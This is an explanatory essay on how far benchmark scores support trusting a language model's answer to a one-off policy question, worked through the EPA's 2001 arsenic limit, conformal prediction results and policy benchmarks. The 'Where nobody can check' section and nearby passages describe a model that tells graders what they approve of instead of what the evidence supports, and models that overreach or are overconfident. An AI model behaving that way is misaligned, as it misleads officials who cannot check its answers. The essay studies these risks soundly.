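# How to validate a language model's answer to a unique high-stakes policy question

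## What makes a policy question unique, and what a sound answer to it contains

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes replies to questions and instructions in ordinary language. Governments have started to use language models in their work. ProPublica, for example, has reported on a plan at the US Transportation Department to draft federal rules with Google's Gemini. Some policy questions call for a single figure, such as how much arsenic to allow in public drinking water. Suppose an official who must set that limit asks a model, which returns a number and two pages of reasons. When a colleague asks why anyone should believe the number, the official replies that the model scored 90% on a test of several thousand difficult questions.

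That score is some evidence of the model's competence, since a model that failed most of the test would be a poor adviser on arsenic or any other subject. But the test questions differ from the official's question in important ways, which a few terms help to explain.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. One question in the benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) asks for the higher heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct, is 24.8. A second language model marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct because it lacks the decimal, and "28.0" as incorrect. Average accuracy is the share of all the questions that a model answers correctly. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.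 If a well-calibrated model attaches "80% sure" to a hundred answers, about eighty of them are right.

Validating an answer means gathering enough evidence that it is sound for the decision at hand, given the consequences of being wrong. Someone who needs the heating value of coke can check a model's reply in an engineering handbook, but the official with the arsenic question is asking about a future regulatory standard (a legally binding limit or requirement), which handbooks cannot list until the government sets it.

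### Why the arsenic question has no answer key

A unique question is one that somebody asks once, for one decision, with no stock of near-identical questions whose answers are known. How much arsenic to allow in drinking water is such a question, even though governments regulate dozens of other contaminants. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared arsenic with chloroform in the rule that set the American arsenic limit, *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Arsenic and Clarifications to Compliance* (2001). Many experiments had traced how chloroform causes cancer: it poisons cells, the surviving tissue keeps multiplying, and tumours follow. Nobody had established even the first step for arsenic, so the agency could not analyse its biology in the same way. A model's perfect record on chloroform would therefore not have shown that its answer on arsenic was right.

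Without a reference answer, there is also nothing to score a model's answer against. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) makes this point about language models and borrows methods from economics for judging survey answers that nobody can check. It also warns that coherence among a model's answers does not show that they are right.

Experience would show only slowly, if at all, whether a limit on arsenic in drinking water was well chosen. In *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (2001), the US National Research Council judged the cancer risks from low concentrations serious enough to concern public health, but too small to detect easily by comparing cancer rates between American regions with more and less arsenic in their water. Such comparisons are difficult because people move, many of them smoke, and arsenic levels vary. A badly chosen limit could therefore stand for decades without anyone noticing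 the harm.

A limit that is too loose lets people die of cancers that water treatment would have prevented, while one that is too strict adds to households' costs. EPA expected those costs to vary widely with the size of the water system. Even at the limit it finally chose, it expected a household to pay about $327 a year on a treated system serving fewer than 100 people, and less than a dollar a year on the largest systems.

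Finally, the question mixes facts with value judgments. The number of cancers a given limit prevents is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to establish, but how much the public should pay to prevent one of them is a value judgment. The two are not always easy to separate. The National Research Council called the choice of curve for estimating risk at low doses "in part, a policy decision", even though that choice is part of work that looks purely scientific.

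### How the United States set its limit

The arsenic case is useful because it is unusually well documented, though it would be a poor test of a model today because the model could repeat the final number from its training text. The US Public Health Service set a limit of 50 micrograms per litre in 1942, which EPA later adopted. In 1996 Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act and ordered EPA to issue a new standard. EPA asked the National Research Council to review the science, and a subcommittee of 16 reported in *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (1999) that the old limit did not meet EPA's own goal for protecting health and needed lowering "as promptly as possible". The subcommittee thought the combined lifetime risk of cancer at 50 micrograms could easily be on the order of 1 in 100. Two members declined to endorse that figure until lung cancer had been analysed as closely as bladder cancer.

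The statute prescribed how EPA should get from the science to a limit. The agency first had to set a health goal at a level that would cause no known or anticipated harm, with a margin of safety. It chose zero because it could not identify a safe threshold. It then had to set the enforceable limit as close to that goal as was feasible, and it judged 3 micrograms feasible for large water systems. The 1996 amendments allowed EPA to choose a looser limit if the benefits at the feasible level did not justify the costs. That limit had to reduce health risks as far as possible at a cost still "justified by the benefits".

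In June 2000 EPA proposed 5 micrograms and asked for comment on 3, 10 and 20. More than 1,100 comments came in. On 22 January 2001 it published a final limit of 10. The EPA estimates behind the choice, in 1999 dollars and at a 3% discount rate, were these:

| Limit (micrograms per litre) | Yearly cost ($ million) | Bladder and lung cancers avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 698 | 57–138 |
| 5 | 415 | 51–100 |
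| 10 | 180 | 37–56 |
| 20 | 67 | 19–20 |

Lowering the limit from 10 to 5 would have cost another $234 million a year and prevented another 14 to 45 cancers. EPA judged that the added benefit did not justify the added cost, so it abandoned its own proposal of 5. It rejected 20 because 10 protected people better and its balance of benefits and costs was about as good.

The rule appeared two days after a change of president, and the new administration suspended it. According to EPA's *Rule-Making History*, the agency postponed the effective date twice, eventually to February 2002, and asked the public again whether the evidence supported a limit of 3, 5, 10 or 20. It also sent the analysis to three outside panels: the National Research Council reviewed the health science, the National Drinking Water Advisory Council reviewed the costs, and a panel convened by EPA's Science Advisory Board reviewed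 the benefits. The National Research Council concluded that the risks of bladder and lung cancer were greater than the estimates EPA had used for the rule. On 31 October 2001, EPA announced that it would not postpone the rule further. The limit stayed at 10, and water suppliers had until January 2006 to meet it.

### The parts of the answer

"Ten micrograms" looks like one answer to one question. Underneath it lie at least five, which call for different kinds of knowledge. EPA's estimate of the health benefits had roughly this form:

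*yearly benefit = people exposed × reduction in each person's yearly risk × value of each case avoided*

The agency compared that benefit with the cost of treatment, and the statute governed how to weigh the two. Each of these pieces went wrong, or could have gone wrong, without affecting the others.

The reduction in risk depends on the dose-response relation, which links the amount of arsenic people swallow to their chance of cancer. The best data came from villages in southwestern Taiwan, where concentrations were far higher than in most American water, so estimating the risk in America meant extending the curve to lower doses. EPA chose one of ten statistical models in a published analysis. Another that also fitted the data well would have put the combined cancer risk 14% lower. The agency then assumed that risk falls in a straight line with dose, but suspected that the true curve drops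 faster, and so concluded that its estimate was most likely an upper bound. The National Research Council's central estimates add up to 30 extra lifetime cases of bladder or lung cancer per 10,000 women and 37 per 10,000 men drinking water at 10 micrograms. EPA's average for the exposed population, with the 10-microgram limit in force, was between 0.6 and 3 per 10,000. The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, since EPA averaged over people with differing water use and exposure, but the Council clearly revised the risk upwards. The Council's estimates also depended on its choice of background cancer rates. Using Taiwan's rates instead of American ones would have cut the estimates by a factor of two or three, and the members could not agree on which to prefer.

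EPA made clerical errors in counting the people exposed. Its proposal drew on two inventories of water systems, so it gave two estimates of how many systems each limit would affect, up to 27% apart. Members of the public noticed the discrepancy. The inventory that EPA then adopted listed no Alaskan systems in the category that serves places such as workplaces and schools. After the state's environmental department objected, EPA added 196 of them, serving about 108,000 people.

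EPA put the wrong version of its main technical document on treatment costs in the public file and cited it as the source of its cost curves. EPA maintained that readers could still follow and criticise the cost estimate, but conceded that they could not reproduce it exactly. In a later sensitivity analysis, it acknowledged that true costs might be 22% above its central estimate.

Valuing the cases avoided mixes fact and judgment more than any other part of the analysis. EPA valued each death prevented at $6.1 million, a figure that economists derive from the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs. At 21 to 30 deaths a year, that gives $130 million to $182 million. EPA had no figure for cancers that patients survive, so it used the $607,000 figure for avoiding a case of chronic bronchitis. Its Science Advisory Board advised it to account for the years between exposure and death in the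 main analysis. EPA declined, saying that nobody knew how long the delay was for arsenic, and made the adjustment only in a side calculation, where the value of a life fell as low as $1.61 million. Someone could accept all the toxicological findings and still reject the limit because they disagreed with this choice.

The answer also depends on the law. Before 1996, the statute gave EPA no power to weigh benefits against costs in this way, so an answer based on that version would have been 3. If "justified" meant that benefits in dollars must exceed costs in dollars, none of the four candidates would have passed on EPA's low estimates. EPA held that the statute did not require strict parity, and it gave weight to harms it could not price, including heart disease and several other cancers.

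Because the parts are multiplied together, their errors can hide one another. An analyst who estimates half the true risk and twice the true number of people exposed still gets the right benefit. The arsenic rule is a less exact example. EPA justified a limit of 10 partly by its belief that it had probably overstated the risk. The Research Council then found the risk higher than EPA had thought, yet the limit stayed at 10. Someone who compared only the final figures would not have noticed a problem. The reasons matter even when the figure is right, because officials must use them to defend the limit and must revise it when they change. An official who does not know which reason was wrong cannot tell whether new evidence calls for a stricter limit or a looser one.

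Language models have the same problem in ordinary professional work. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how models interpret leases, treats an answer's correctness, the evidence given for it and the decision to answer at all as things that can fail independently. A model may state the right figure but cite a passage that does not support it, or answer confidently when the documents leave the matter open.

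### What "sound" can mean

The parts of an answer differ in kind, so they have to meet different standards. Some can be factually correct, such as the claims that Alaska has those 196 water systems and that the amended statute contains the clause on costs and benefits. A benchmark with reference answers like 24.8 tests this kind of correctness, so a good score lends some support to the factual parts of a model's answer. A recommendation such as "the limit should be 10" cannot be checked by looking it up.

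An answer may also be sound in the sense that it follows well from the evidence. EPA's straight-line assumption is an example. EPA had no account of how arsenic causes cancer and no data for choosing among hundreds of possible curves. It kept its default and explained why, and its outside scientific reviewers agreed that there was no better alternative given the available science. The true curve may still not be a straight line. A reviewer has to read the reasoning to judge it, because good reasoning from limited evidence can lead to a false conclusion and a lucky guess can be correct.

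The remaining sense is political and legal, and it requires that those entitled to decide can accept the answer. Congress had given this decision to EPA. The National Research Council panel of 2001 had nine members with expertise in fields such as epidemiology, toxicology and statistics, and its terms of reference excluded economics and regulatory decisions. The panel could tell EPA that the agency's risk estimates were too low, but it had no authority to say that the country should therefore pay for a standard of 5. A language model has no such authority either, whatever its scores, and an agency that adopts a model's number has to be able to defend it as its own.

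An answer can be accepted for a long time without being correct. The limit of 50 micrograms of arsenic per liter of drinking water was lawful, and water suppliers across the country followed it for decades. When the National Research Council examined the limit in 1999, it found no human study large enough to show whether water at that level caused cancer.

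## Theory: what an average score implies about one answer

The official in the arsenic example relied on a score of 90%, which is the model's average accuracy over a whole set of questions. The official has only one question to settle, so a more useful figure would be the model's conditional reliability, which is the chance that an answer is right given the particular question, or narrow kind of question, asked. Simple arithmetic shows that the two figures can differ greatly.

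Suppose that 98% of the questions in a test are of familiar kinds, and a model answers 97% of those correctly. The other 2% are of one unfamiliar kind, and the model gets them all wrong. Its average accuracy is 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%. If it had answered the unfamiliar questions as accurately as the rest, it would have scored 97%, so failing all of them lowers its score by only about two points. A model that scores 90% could be wrong on every question of a kind that makes up a tenth of the test, if it answers all the others correctly.

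### What a flawless record proves

If the model answers *n* questions without a mistake, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 correct answers, the bound is 1%. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher error rate would make such a run even less likely.

The rule holds only for questions drawn from the same pool as the test questions, by the same random process. Even then, it bounds only an average over the pool. Suppose a model always gets one kind of question wrong, and that kind makes up one in a thousand of the pool. A random sample of 300 questions will contain none of that kind about 74% of the time, so a model with no other weakness would usually get a perfect score.

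The rule of three gives no bound for the arsenic question, however long the run of correct answers on other questions, because nobody drew the arsenic question at random from a pool.

### Guarantees on average and guarantees for one case

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, studied the gap between averages and single cases in a general form. In their example, a doctor uses the records of earlier patients to tell a new one that a drug should lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. The range "covers" the outcome if the actual fall lies inside it. Write *X* for the patient's age, history and symptoms, *Y* for the outcome and *C(X)* for the range. There are then two things the doctor might mean by "95% reliable":

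*marginal coverage: P(Y lies in C(X)) ≥ 95%, averaged over all patients*

*conditional coverage: P(Y lies in C(X), given X = x) ≥ 95%, for almost every x*

The doctor's ranges can have 95% marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25. If those patients make up 4% of the clinic, the ranges for everyone else need to be right about 99% of the time. A young patient therefore can't rely on the 95% figure, and an official can't rely on a model's average score if their one question happens to be the kind it gets wrong.

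Split conformal prediction is an easy way to get marginal coverage. The doctor fits any prediction rule to half of the old records, then uses it on the other half and lists how far off each prediction was. The doctor finds the distance that about 95% of those errors stay within, and gives each new patient a range that extends that far on either side of the prediction. If the new patient is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order in which they arrived carries no information, the new patient's error is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking with the listed errors. The range therefore covers the outcome at least 95% of the time, with no assumption about how the drug works.

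However, if a method guarantees conditional coverage whatever the data are like, its ranges have infinite expected length at almost every *x*, except for exact combinations of features that have a positive probability of recurring. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved this result, which Barber and colleagues restate. The doctor could say only that a patient's blood pressure might rise or fall by any amount. Lee and Ren (2025) explain the intuition in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*. When features vary continuously, no earlier patient matches the new one exactly, so the records hold no direct information about how widely outcomes vary for that patient. Without further assumptions, patients just like this one might respond quite differently from their nearest neighbours.

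### The price of protecting small groups

An obvious compromise is to require 95% coverage in every group above a certain size, rather than for each patient. One crude way to achieve this is to make the overall error rate much lower, and Barber and colleagues' Lemma 1 shows how low is enough. Let α be the highest acceptable error rate within a group, and δ the smallest share of all cases that a group may have. If the overall error rate is at most α × δ, then the error rate in every such group is at most α.

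The proof takes one line. Errors inside the group are only some of all the errors, so

*αδ ≥ P(error) ≥ P(error and in the group) = P(in the group) × P(error, given in the group) ≥ δ × P(error, given in the group)*

and dividing both ends by δ gives the result.

Suppose an agency wants an error rate of at most 5% on a kind of question that makes up 1% of the total. To guarantee this from the overall error rate alone, the overall rate has to be at most 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%, or one error in 2,000 answers. By the rule of three, establishing that would take about 6,000 questions answered without a mistake. About 60 of them would be the kind the agency cares about, and 60 correct answers to such questions would have been enough to support the 5% bound. The other 5,940 add nothing unless one assumes that reliability on them carries over.

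One might hope that a cleverer method could avoid this price. Barber and colleagues prove that it cannot, if it has to protect every group of the minimum size and may assume nothing about the data. Their Theorem 2 puts a floor under the average width of the ranges:

*average width ≥ the smallest value, for c between 0 and 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)*

Here *L(q)* is the smallest average width that ranges with overall coverage *q* could have if somebody knew the true distribution of the data. Setting *c* to 1 gives *L(1 − αδ)*, the width that the crude approach needs. Lower values of *c* describe a method that sometimes returns an empty range and otherwise an even wider one, which formally meets the requirement but doesn't help a patient. To get 95% coverage in every group that makes up a tenth of the clinic, the doctor must give everyone ranges wide enough for 99.5% coverage.

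### How far this applies to written answers

The theorem assumes that old and new cases are independent draws from one distribution, that the outcome is a real number, and that no exact combination of features has a positive probability of recurring. Lemma 1 assumes much less and applies to anything we can mark right or wrong and sort into groups, including paragraphs of text.

The results about width are harder to apply. They apply fairly directly to the numbers in the arsenic answer, such as the cancer risk at 10 micrograms per litre, because a model could give a range for them. A written argument has no width, but it can be vague, which has a similar effect to widening a range because a reply that claims less is less likely to be wrong.

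A unique question fits the condition about recurrence well, since that exact question has not come up before. But it fits the condition about a common distribution poorly, and without that condition even the average guarantee no longer holds.

People can sometimes have good grounds for trusting one answer, because the theorem concerns only guarantees without assumptions, and people are entitled to make assumptions. Barber and colleagues note that statisticians who assume that outcomes change smoothly as features change can get close to conditional coverage as their data grow. The result then depends largely on the assumption, which somebody has to defend with knowledge of the subject. For example, EPA could not have defended an assumption that arsenic behaves like chloroform.

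### A repair that works for groups

A practical solution is to calibrate the method separately for each group, or to let the cutoff vary with the features that define the groups. This requires naming the groups in advance and having enough checked cases in each. Lee and Ren point out that dividing a modest sample too finely leaves too few cases in each group for the ranges to be informative.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied this idea to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model even then. They built on a filter by Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto that splits a model's reply into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those that score below a cutoff. The filter uses earlier replies, whose claims have been labelled true or false, to set the cutoff so that, say, 90% of the filtered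 replies contain no false claim.

One test question was how often people need a shingles vaccine. GPT-3.5-Turbo's reply was that doctors typically recommend it from age 50, in two doses two to six months apart, once in a lifetime, and that it is best to consult a healthcare provider. At a guaranteed level of 90%, the filter deleted nearly all of this. Cherian and colleagues then let the level vary by question, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims in each reply. For the shingles question the level was 63%, and the filter kept almost the whole reply.

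The 63% is a frequency for a group of replies. Among replies to similar questions that carry a level in the sixties, roughly 63% contain no false claim. The individual reply about shingles either contains a false claim or does not.

The same researchers asked the model for short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, this time allowing up to three false claims in each. With a single cutoff for everyone, the failure rate varied with how many people had viewed the person's page. Their own method held the failure rate at the target for every level of page views by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

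These guarantees are only as reliable as the labels they are based on. In the medical experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo itself labeled each claim as supported or unsupported by a reference reply, and a language model had written many of those replies. Cherian and colleagues also warn that new questions may not be comparable to the earlier ones, in which case the guarantee need not hold.

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, show that a method can meet its target on average but fall far short on some groups of questions. Their method samples several answers to a question, scores each with a second program and keeps those that meet a cutoff, aiming to keep at least one correct answer. In a simulation with a 90% target and questions grouped by difficulty, a single cutoff succeeded 90.2% of the time overall but only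 57.4% in the worst group. A cutoff that varied with difficulty raised the worst group's rate to 88.7%. On trivia questions put to Llama-3-8B, with a 70% target, the best version of the method raised the worst group's rate from 49.3% to 69.2%. On school mathematics, with a 95% target, that rate rose from about 80% to 89%, still well below the target.

The repair works, but its guarantee is modest. In the simulation, the sets held about 16 candidate answers on average. An official who received 16 possible arsenic limits, with an assurance that at least one was right, would be little closer to choosing one. More fundamentally, the method's cutoffs are calculated from questions whose answers someone has already marked correct or incorrect, and no such set of past arsenic limits exists.

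### Choosing the group

Ye and colleagues' results depended on which features of the questions they used to set the cutoff. For the trivia questions, coverage in the worst group ranged from 45% to 63% with the basic version of their method.

To estimate the chance that an answer is right, one looks at the success rate in a group of similar cases, called its reference class. Every case belongs to many such classes. The arsenic question is about toxicology and American law, has a number for an answer, and involves estimating harm at doses too low to observe. Suppose a model gets 95% of toxicology questions right, 80% of questions about drinking water law and 50% of questions that involve extending a curve beyond the data. All three figures would be accurate, but they would give the official three different levels of trust in the same answer.

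Choosing a narrower class makes it more relevant to this question but leaves fewer cases in it. The narrowest class contains only this question, for which nobody has a result. The class therefore has to be broader than that, but the statistics don't determine how much broader.

Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of this problem affect all the main interpretations of probability, though philosophers used to treat it as a problem for people who define probability as frequency. One of these interpretations treats a probability as a person's degree of belief, so the official still faces the problem after saying, "I only mean that I am 90% confident." *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a degree of belief leaves open which objective facts should constrain the belief.

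*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that someone who makes many predictions at once can use statistical tools to reduce conflicts between reference classes efficiently. An agency that put thousands of routine questions to a model could benefit from this. However, the paper says that these tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case. Ideally, the probability would stay the same however one divided up the class, but the paper points out that nobody can find or even verify such a probability with finite data.

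### Why hard questions reach regulators

Test questions and regulators' questions are also selected differently. Benchmark writers need reference answers, so they choose questions that somebody has already settled. Officials can look up the answers to settled questions, so the questions that reach a regulator, and perhaps a model, are disproportionately unsettled.

This selection effect can be large. Suppose a model is right on 95% of settled questions and 60% of unsettled ones, and that 99 in 100 questions people ask are settled. Its accuracy across all of them is almost 95%. If eight in ten of the questions that reach a regulator are unsettled, its accuracy there is 67%. No benchmark of settled questions would reveal the gap, because nobody can measure the 60% until the unsettled questions are settled.

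We also have reason to expect the two figures to differ. A model may have read the answer to a settled question, or something close to it, in its training text, but to answer an unsettled question it has to weigh evidence that specialists still disagree about. A high score on settled questions can therefore come largely from recall, with little weighing of evidence.

The effect has limits, because forecasting questions can test a model on matters that nobody knew at the time. They are unsettled when somebody asks them and settled a few months later. An unsettled question also usually has settled parts, such as what the amended Safe Drinking Water Act says about costs and benefits. That part resembles thousands of other questions, so a model's record on reading statutes is relevant to it.

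### The case for relying on a track record

People routinely trust someone's judgment on a new problem because that person succeeded on earlier ones, and they are often right to. A client will hire an engineer who has built forty sound bridges to build another on a site unlike any of the others, without asking for a guarantee that holds under every possible distribution of bridges. The scientists who reviewed the arsenic limit for the National Research Council had no record of correct arsenic limits either, since no such record could exist. An official can't use a standard of evidence to choose between advisers if it rules out all of them.

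In *Project ideas* (2024), Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, argues that models can earn this kind of trust more rigorously than people can, because experimenters can control what a model has seen. They can withhold the answers to a whole set of questions and check whether the model works them out. If it does so systematically, the article argues, this indicates that it reports the truth honestly and without much bias, and that its way of investigating leads towards the truth. This addresses the worry about recall, because a model cannot have memorised an answer it never saw. The article also suggests finding methods of reasoning that succeed where the truth is known, and then using them where it is not.

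Testing a model in many fields strengthens the argument. Suppose a model does well in all 60 fields that testers try, none of which its developers had prepared it for. Applying the rule of three to fields instead of questions, we can be 95% confident that the model does badly in fewer than about 5% of fields. That is a much better reason to trust it in the next field than 60 correct answers in one subject. But the bound holds only if the next field resembles a random draw from the same collection, and the arsenic question differs from all 60 fields because testers can't tell whether an answer to it is right.

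A model's success on related questions may also be weaker evidence than one would expect. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) gave models rows from 31 tables of data on subjects such as medicine, finance and transport, and asked them to predict one column from the others. For GPT-4o-mini, 81% of the variation in performance was between tasks on the same table, so success on some columns was little reason to expect success on another. This is partly because some columns are hard to predict by any method. When Ren and colleagues compared the model with a conventional program trained on the data, the choice of table explained 53% of the variation in relative performance, so the model's skill did vary somewhat by subject. But an official who needs a correct answer cares about absolute performance, and the choice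 of table explained only 19% of the variation in that.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) extends the track-record argument towards questions that nobody can check. Forecasts more than a year ahead take too long to resolve to be useful for training a model. The article proposes using forecasts one to twelve months ahead to learn which kinds of argument tend to lead to accurate predictions, then applying those lessons to longer horizons. It recommends stating the lessons in terms people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work, so that people can judge whether they still make sense further out. A related approach, testing models on past decisions, belongs with the evidence from consequences.

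This is a sensible plan, and it would give an official far better grounds for trust than a benchmark score. It still depends on the longer-term questions resembling the shorter-term ones in relevant ways. We can eventually check a forecast for next year, but the cancers that an arsenic limit prevents may never show up clearly in the statistics.

### Predicting success one question at a time

Another response is to predict success on each question from what that question requires, instead of relying on overall records. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Someone who knows only that average cannot say how likely the model is to solve a particular AIME problem, even a very easy or very hard one.

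"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" introduces 18 scales for the demands of a question, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and how unusual the question is. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, from 0 to 5 or above. The same scales can describe a model's abilities. An ability of 4 means that the model gets about half of the questions at level 4 right. In the paper's illustration, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. One can predict that the model will fail because its ability on the second scale is below the question's demand.

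For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical program to predict which questions the model would get right, using these ratings and one for how easy the answer is to guess. When they compared a question that the model got right with one that it got wrong, the program had given the first better odds about 84% of the time on familiar kinds of question, 81% on tasks that it had not trained on and 75% on whole benchmarks that it had not trained on. Average accuracy gives every question the same odds, so it would do no better than a coin toss on this test.

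That is a substantial improvement on an average, and it shows that conditional reliability is partly predictable given assumptions about what makes questions hard. The decline from 84% to 75% also matters, because a unique policy question is further from the training data than another benchmark is. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to gaps in their data, since their 63 tasks do not cover every combination of demands and include few extremely hard questions. The program also learns from answers that somebody has marked right or wrong, so the selection effect applies to it.

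*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends this approach to a model's tendencies, such as whether it withholds answers it could have given or answers confidently beyond what it knows. Measuring these tendencies seems useful for policy work, because the sound reply to part of the arsenic question is that the evidence does not settle it, and a model inclined to overreach will give a number anyway.

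So far, the simpler method of asking the model how likely it is to be right has worked poorly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model tested was overconfident, although newer Claude models tended to be less so. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared a model's confidence in its own answers with the average confidence of 20 models. In all but one case, where the two were nearly equal, the average better predicted whether the individual model would succeed. This suggests that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how hard a question looks to models in general, and little about its own particular abilities. Other questions may work better. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues found that asking 12 models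 about the effort a task required gave less overoptimistic estimates than asking how confident they were.

Ren and colleagues had more success with signals that need no answer key. The pattern of a model's predictions on a task, such as how widely they vary from row to row, strongly indicated how well the model would do. But the researchers measured that pattern across up to a thousand rows of the same table, and a unique question provides only one. They also advise continuing to use checked answers when the stakes are high.

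### Where nobody can check

Track records and question-level predictions both rest on answers that people were able to check. Whether they extend to answers that people can't check depends partly on the model's honesty, as well as its ability. Two models could have identical records even if one gives the answer that the evidence best supports and the other gives the answer that its graders are most likely to approve. Both give the same answers wherever the graders can tell right from wrong. They may give different answers to questions that nobody can grade, and no amount of further testing on gradable questions will show which of the two models a user has.

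Experiments can narrow the uncertainty. Researchers could train a model to answer honestly in some subjects, give it no feedback in another, and have specialists check its answers there. It would be encouraging if honesty repeatedly carried over. But the omitted subject would still be one that specialists can check, and the model might have picked up honest habits there from its training text, where people discuss checkable matters at length.

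*AI for AI for Epistemics*, also from Forethought, uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for powerful tools steering people's thinking away from the truth in ways they don't notice. The article attributes models' skill at programming partly to how easy it is to check whether a program works. Where no such check exists, developers may end up rewarding what people find convincing. Using AI systems as judges doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to make sure that the first judge's errors shrink rather than grow. Forethought still expects most of these tools to become fairly useful by relying on the underlying models' generally sensible judgment. It expects the problem to become serious when people try to make the tools very good.

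Forethought extends the warning to questions that have a definite answer which is hard to get at, such as very long-range forecasts. The cancer risk from low doses of arsenic is one of these questions. Other parts of the arsenic answer are easier to test. If the official wants a model to count the people served by water systems above a given concentration, staff can ask it for 60 similar counts from past rules and check them by hand. If all 60 are right, that would support an error rate below about 5% for that task.

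## Benchmarks of policy and regulatory knowledge

Researchers have built several benchmarks that give officials better evidence than a score on general questions, because the tasks are closer to their work. They test whether models can judge claims about policy reports, explain the rules of a benefits programme, recall and apply government policies, or reconstruct the official reasons for a law. Even good models make many mistakes on most of these tests. Like other benchmarks, they cover only questions that somebody has already settled.

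### Reading policy reports

An agency that consults a model about arsenic will want it to read long technical documents accurately. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, presents a benchmark of claims about research reports. A model judges how faithful each claim is to its source, using six grades of truthfulness instead of true or false. The finer grades show how the model handles claims that are partly inaccurate, unsupported by the report, or supported only by inference.

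In the arsenic case, for example, a claim that the National Research Council recommended a limit of 10 micrograms sounds plausible, but a careful reader would call it unsupported because the Council reviewed only the science.

In preliminary tests, the systems graded between 48% and 54% of the claims correctly. Random guessing among six grades would be right about 17% of the time, so the systems did much better than chance but still misjudged about half the claims. The overall figure also counts all mistakes equally, whether a system confuses two similar grades or accepts a baseless claim as true. Abdurahaman and colleagues tested only baseline configurations, and they recommend trying newer reasoning models and other ways of retrieving text. They also tried to automate writing the claims, but the AI systems had difficulty producing good complex claims, and people had to correct much of their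 output.

Models have related weaknesses when they turn scientific papers into policy briefs. *Sci2Pol* (2025), which tests this task, reports that models commonly leave out essential findings, invent numbers or causal claims, write too technically, and make vague recommendations with little evidence behind them.

### Answering questions about food assistance

*Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests whether models can answer the questions of people who receive or want to apply for benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the largest nutrition programme in the United States. The federal government pays for SNAP, but states administer it, and in some states counties do, so the rules vary from place to place. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, prepared 459 questions for the benchmark and used 230 of them for its published scores.

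SNAP specialists validated about six or seven criteria for a reliable answer to each question. One language model plays the client and answers follow-up questions, and another grades the conversation. The score is the share of criteria that the tested model's answers meet. Vals AI's summary describes the top score as the share of questions answered correctly, but a model could meet 70% of the criteria on every question and never give a complete answer.

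In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 71.7% when it could search the web and ask the client questions. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 62.1%. Vals AI concluded that no general-purpose model could be trusted with SNAP guidance. It has since retired that version of the test as "saturated" and replaced it with version 1.1. As of 12 October 2026, the top score Vals AI reported on the new version was 76.9%, for Claude Opus 5.

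The same models scored differently in the two versions. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 62.1% to 68.1%, while Claude Fable 5 fell from 71.7% to 70.4%. In the first version, letting models ask follow-up questions raised the average score by about 7 points, roughly as much as letting them search the web. In version 1.1, follow-up questions added 24.5 points and web search only 4.5. An agency deciding which feature to pay for would have reached a different conclusion depending on which version it used.

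Scores also varied by topic, although many topics had only a few questions. The figures below are averages over the dozen or so models in each study, with both web search and follow-up questions.

| Topic | Questions | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification periods | 2 | 66.7% | 86.1% |
| Periodic reports | 2 | 71.8% | 68.1% |
| Denial of benefits | 3 | 38.9% | 41.2% |
| Benefit cards | 20 | 53.0% | 60.3% |
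| Household composition | 22 | 53.2% | 55.1% |
| Work requirements | 33 | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| Income | 43 | 53.7% | 54.8% |

In the first version, the topic averages ranged from about 39% to 72%, but the topics at both extremes had only two or three questions each. Among topics with at least ten questions, the averages ranged from 53% to 70%. The average for certification periods, which has two questions, rose by 19 points between versions, while the averages for income and work requirements barely changed. An official should therefore give little weight to a topic score without knowing how many questions it is based on.

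The specialists' account of where models did badly is probably more useful than the ranking of topics. Models did badly when an answer depended on a local office's procedures, which often appear in no public document, and they tended to do badly on recent changes in the law. They also made more mistakes when several rules interacted, such as those on household composition, deductions and state thresholds. The arsenic question would pose all three difficulties because of the missing Alaskan water systems, the 1996 amendments and the several estimates behind the final figure.

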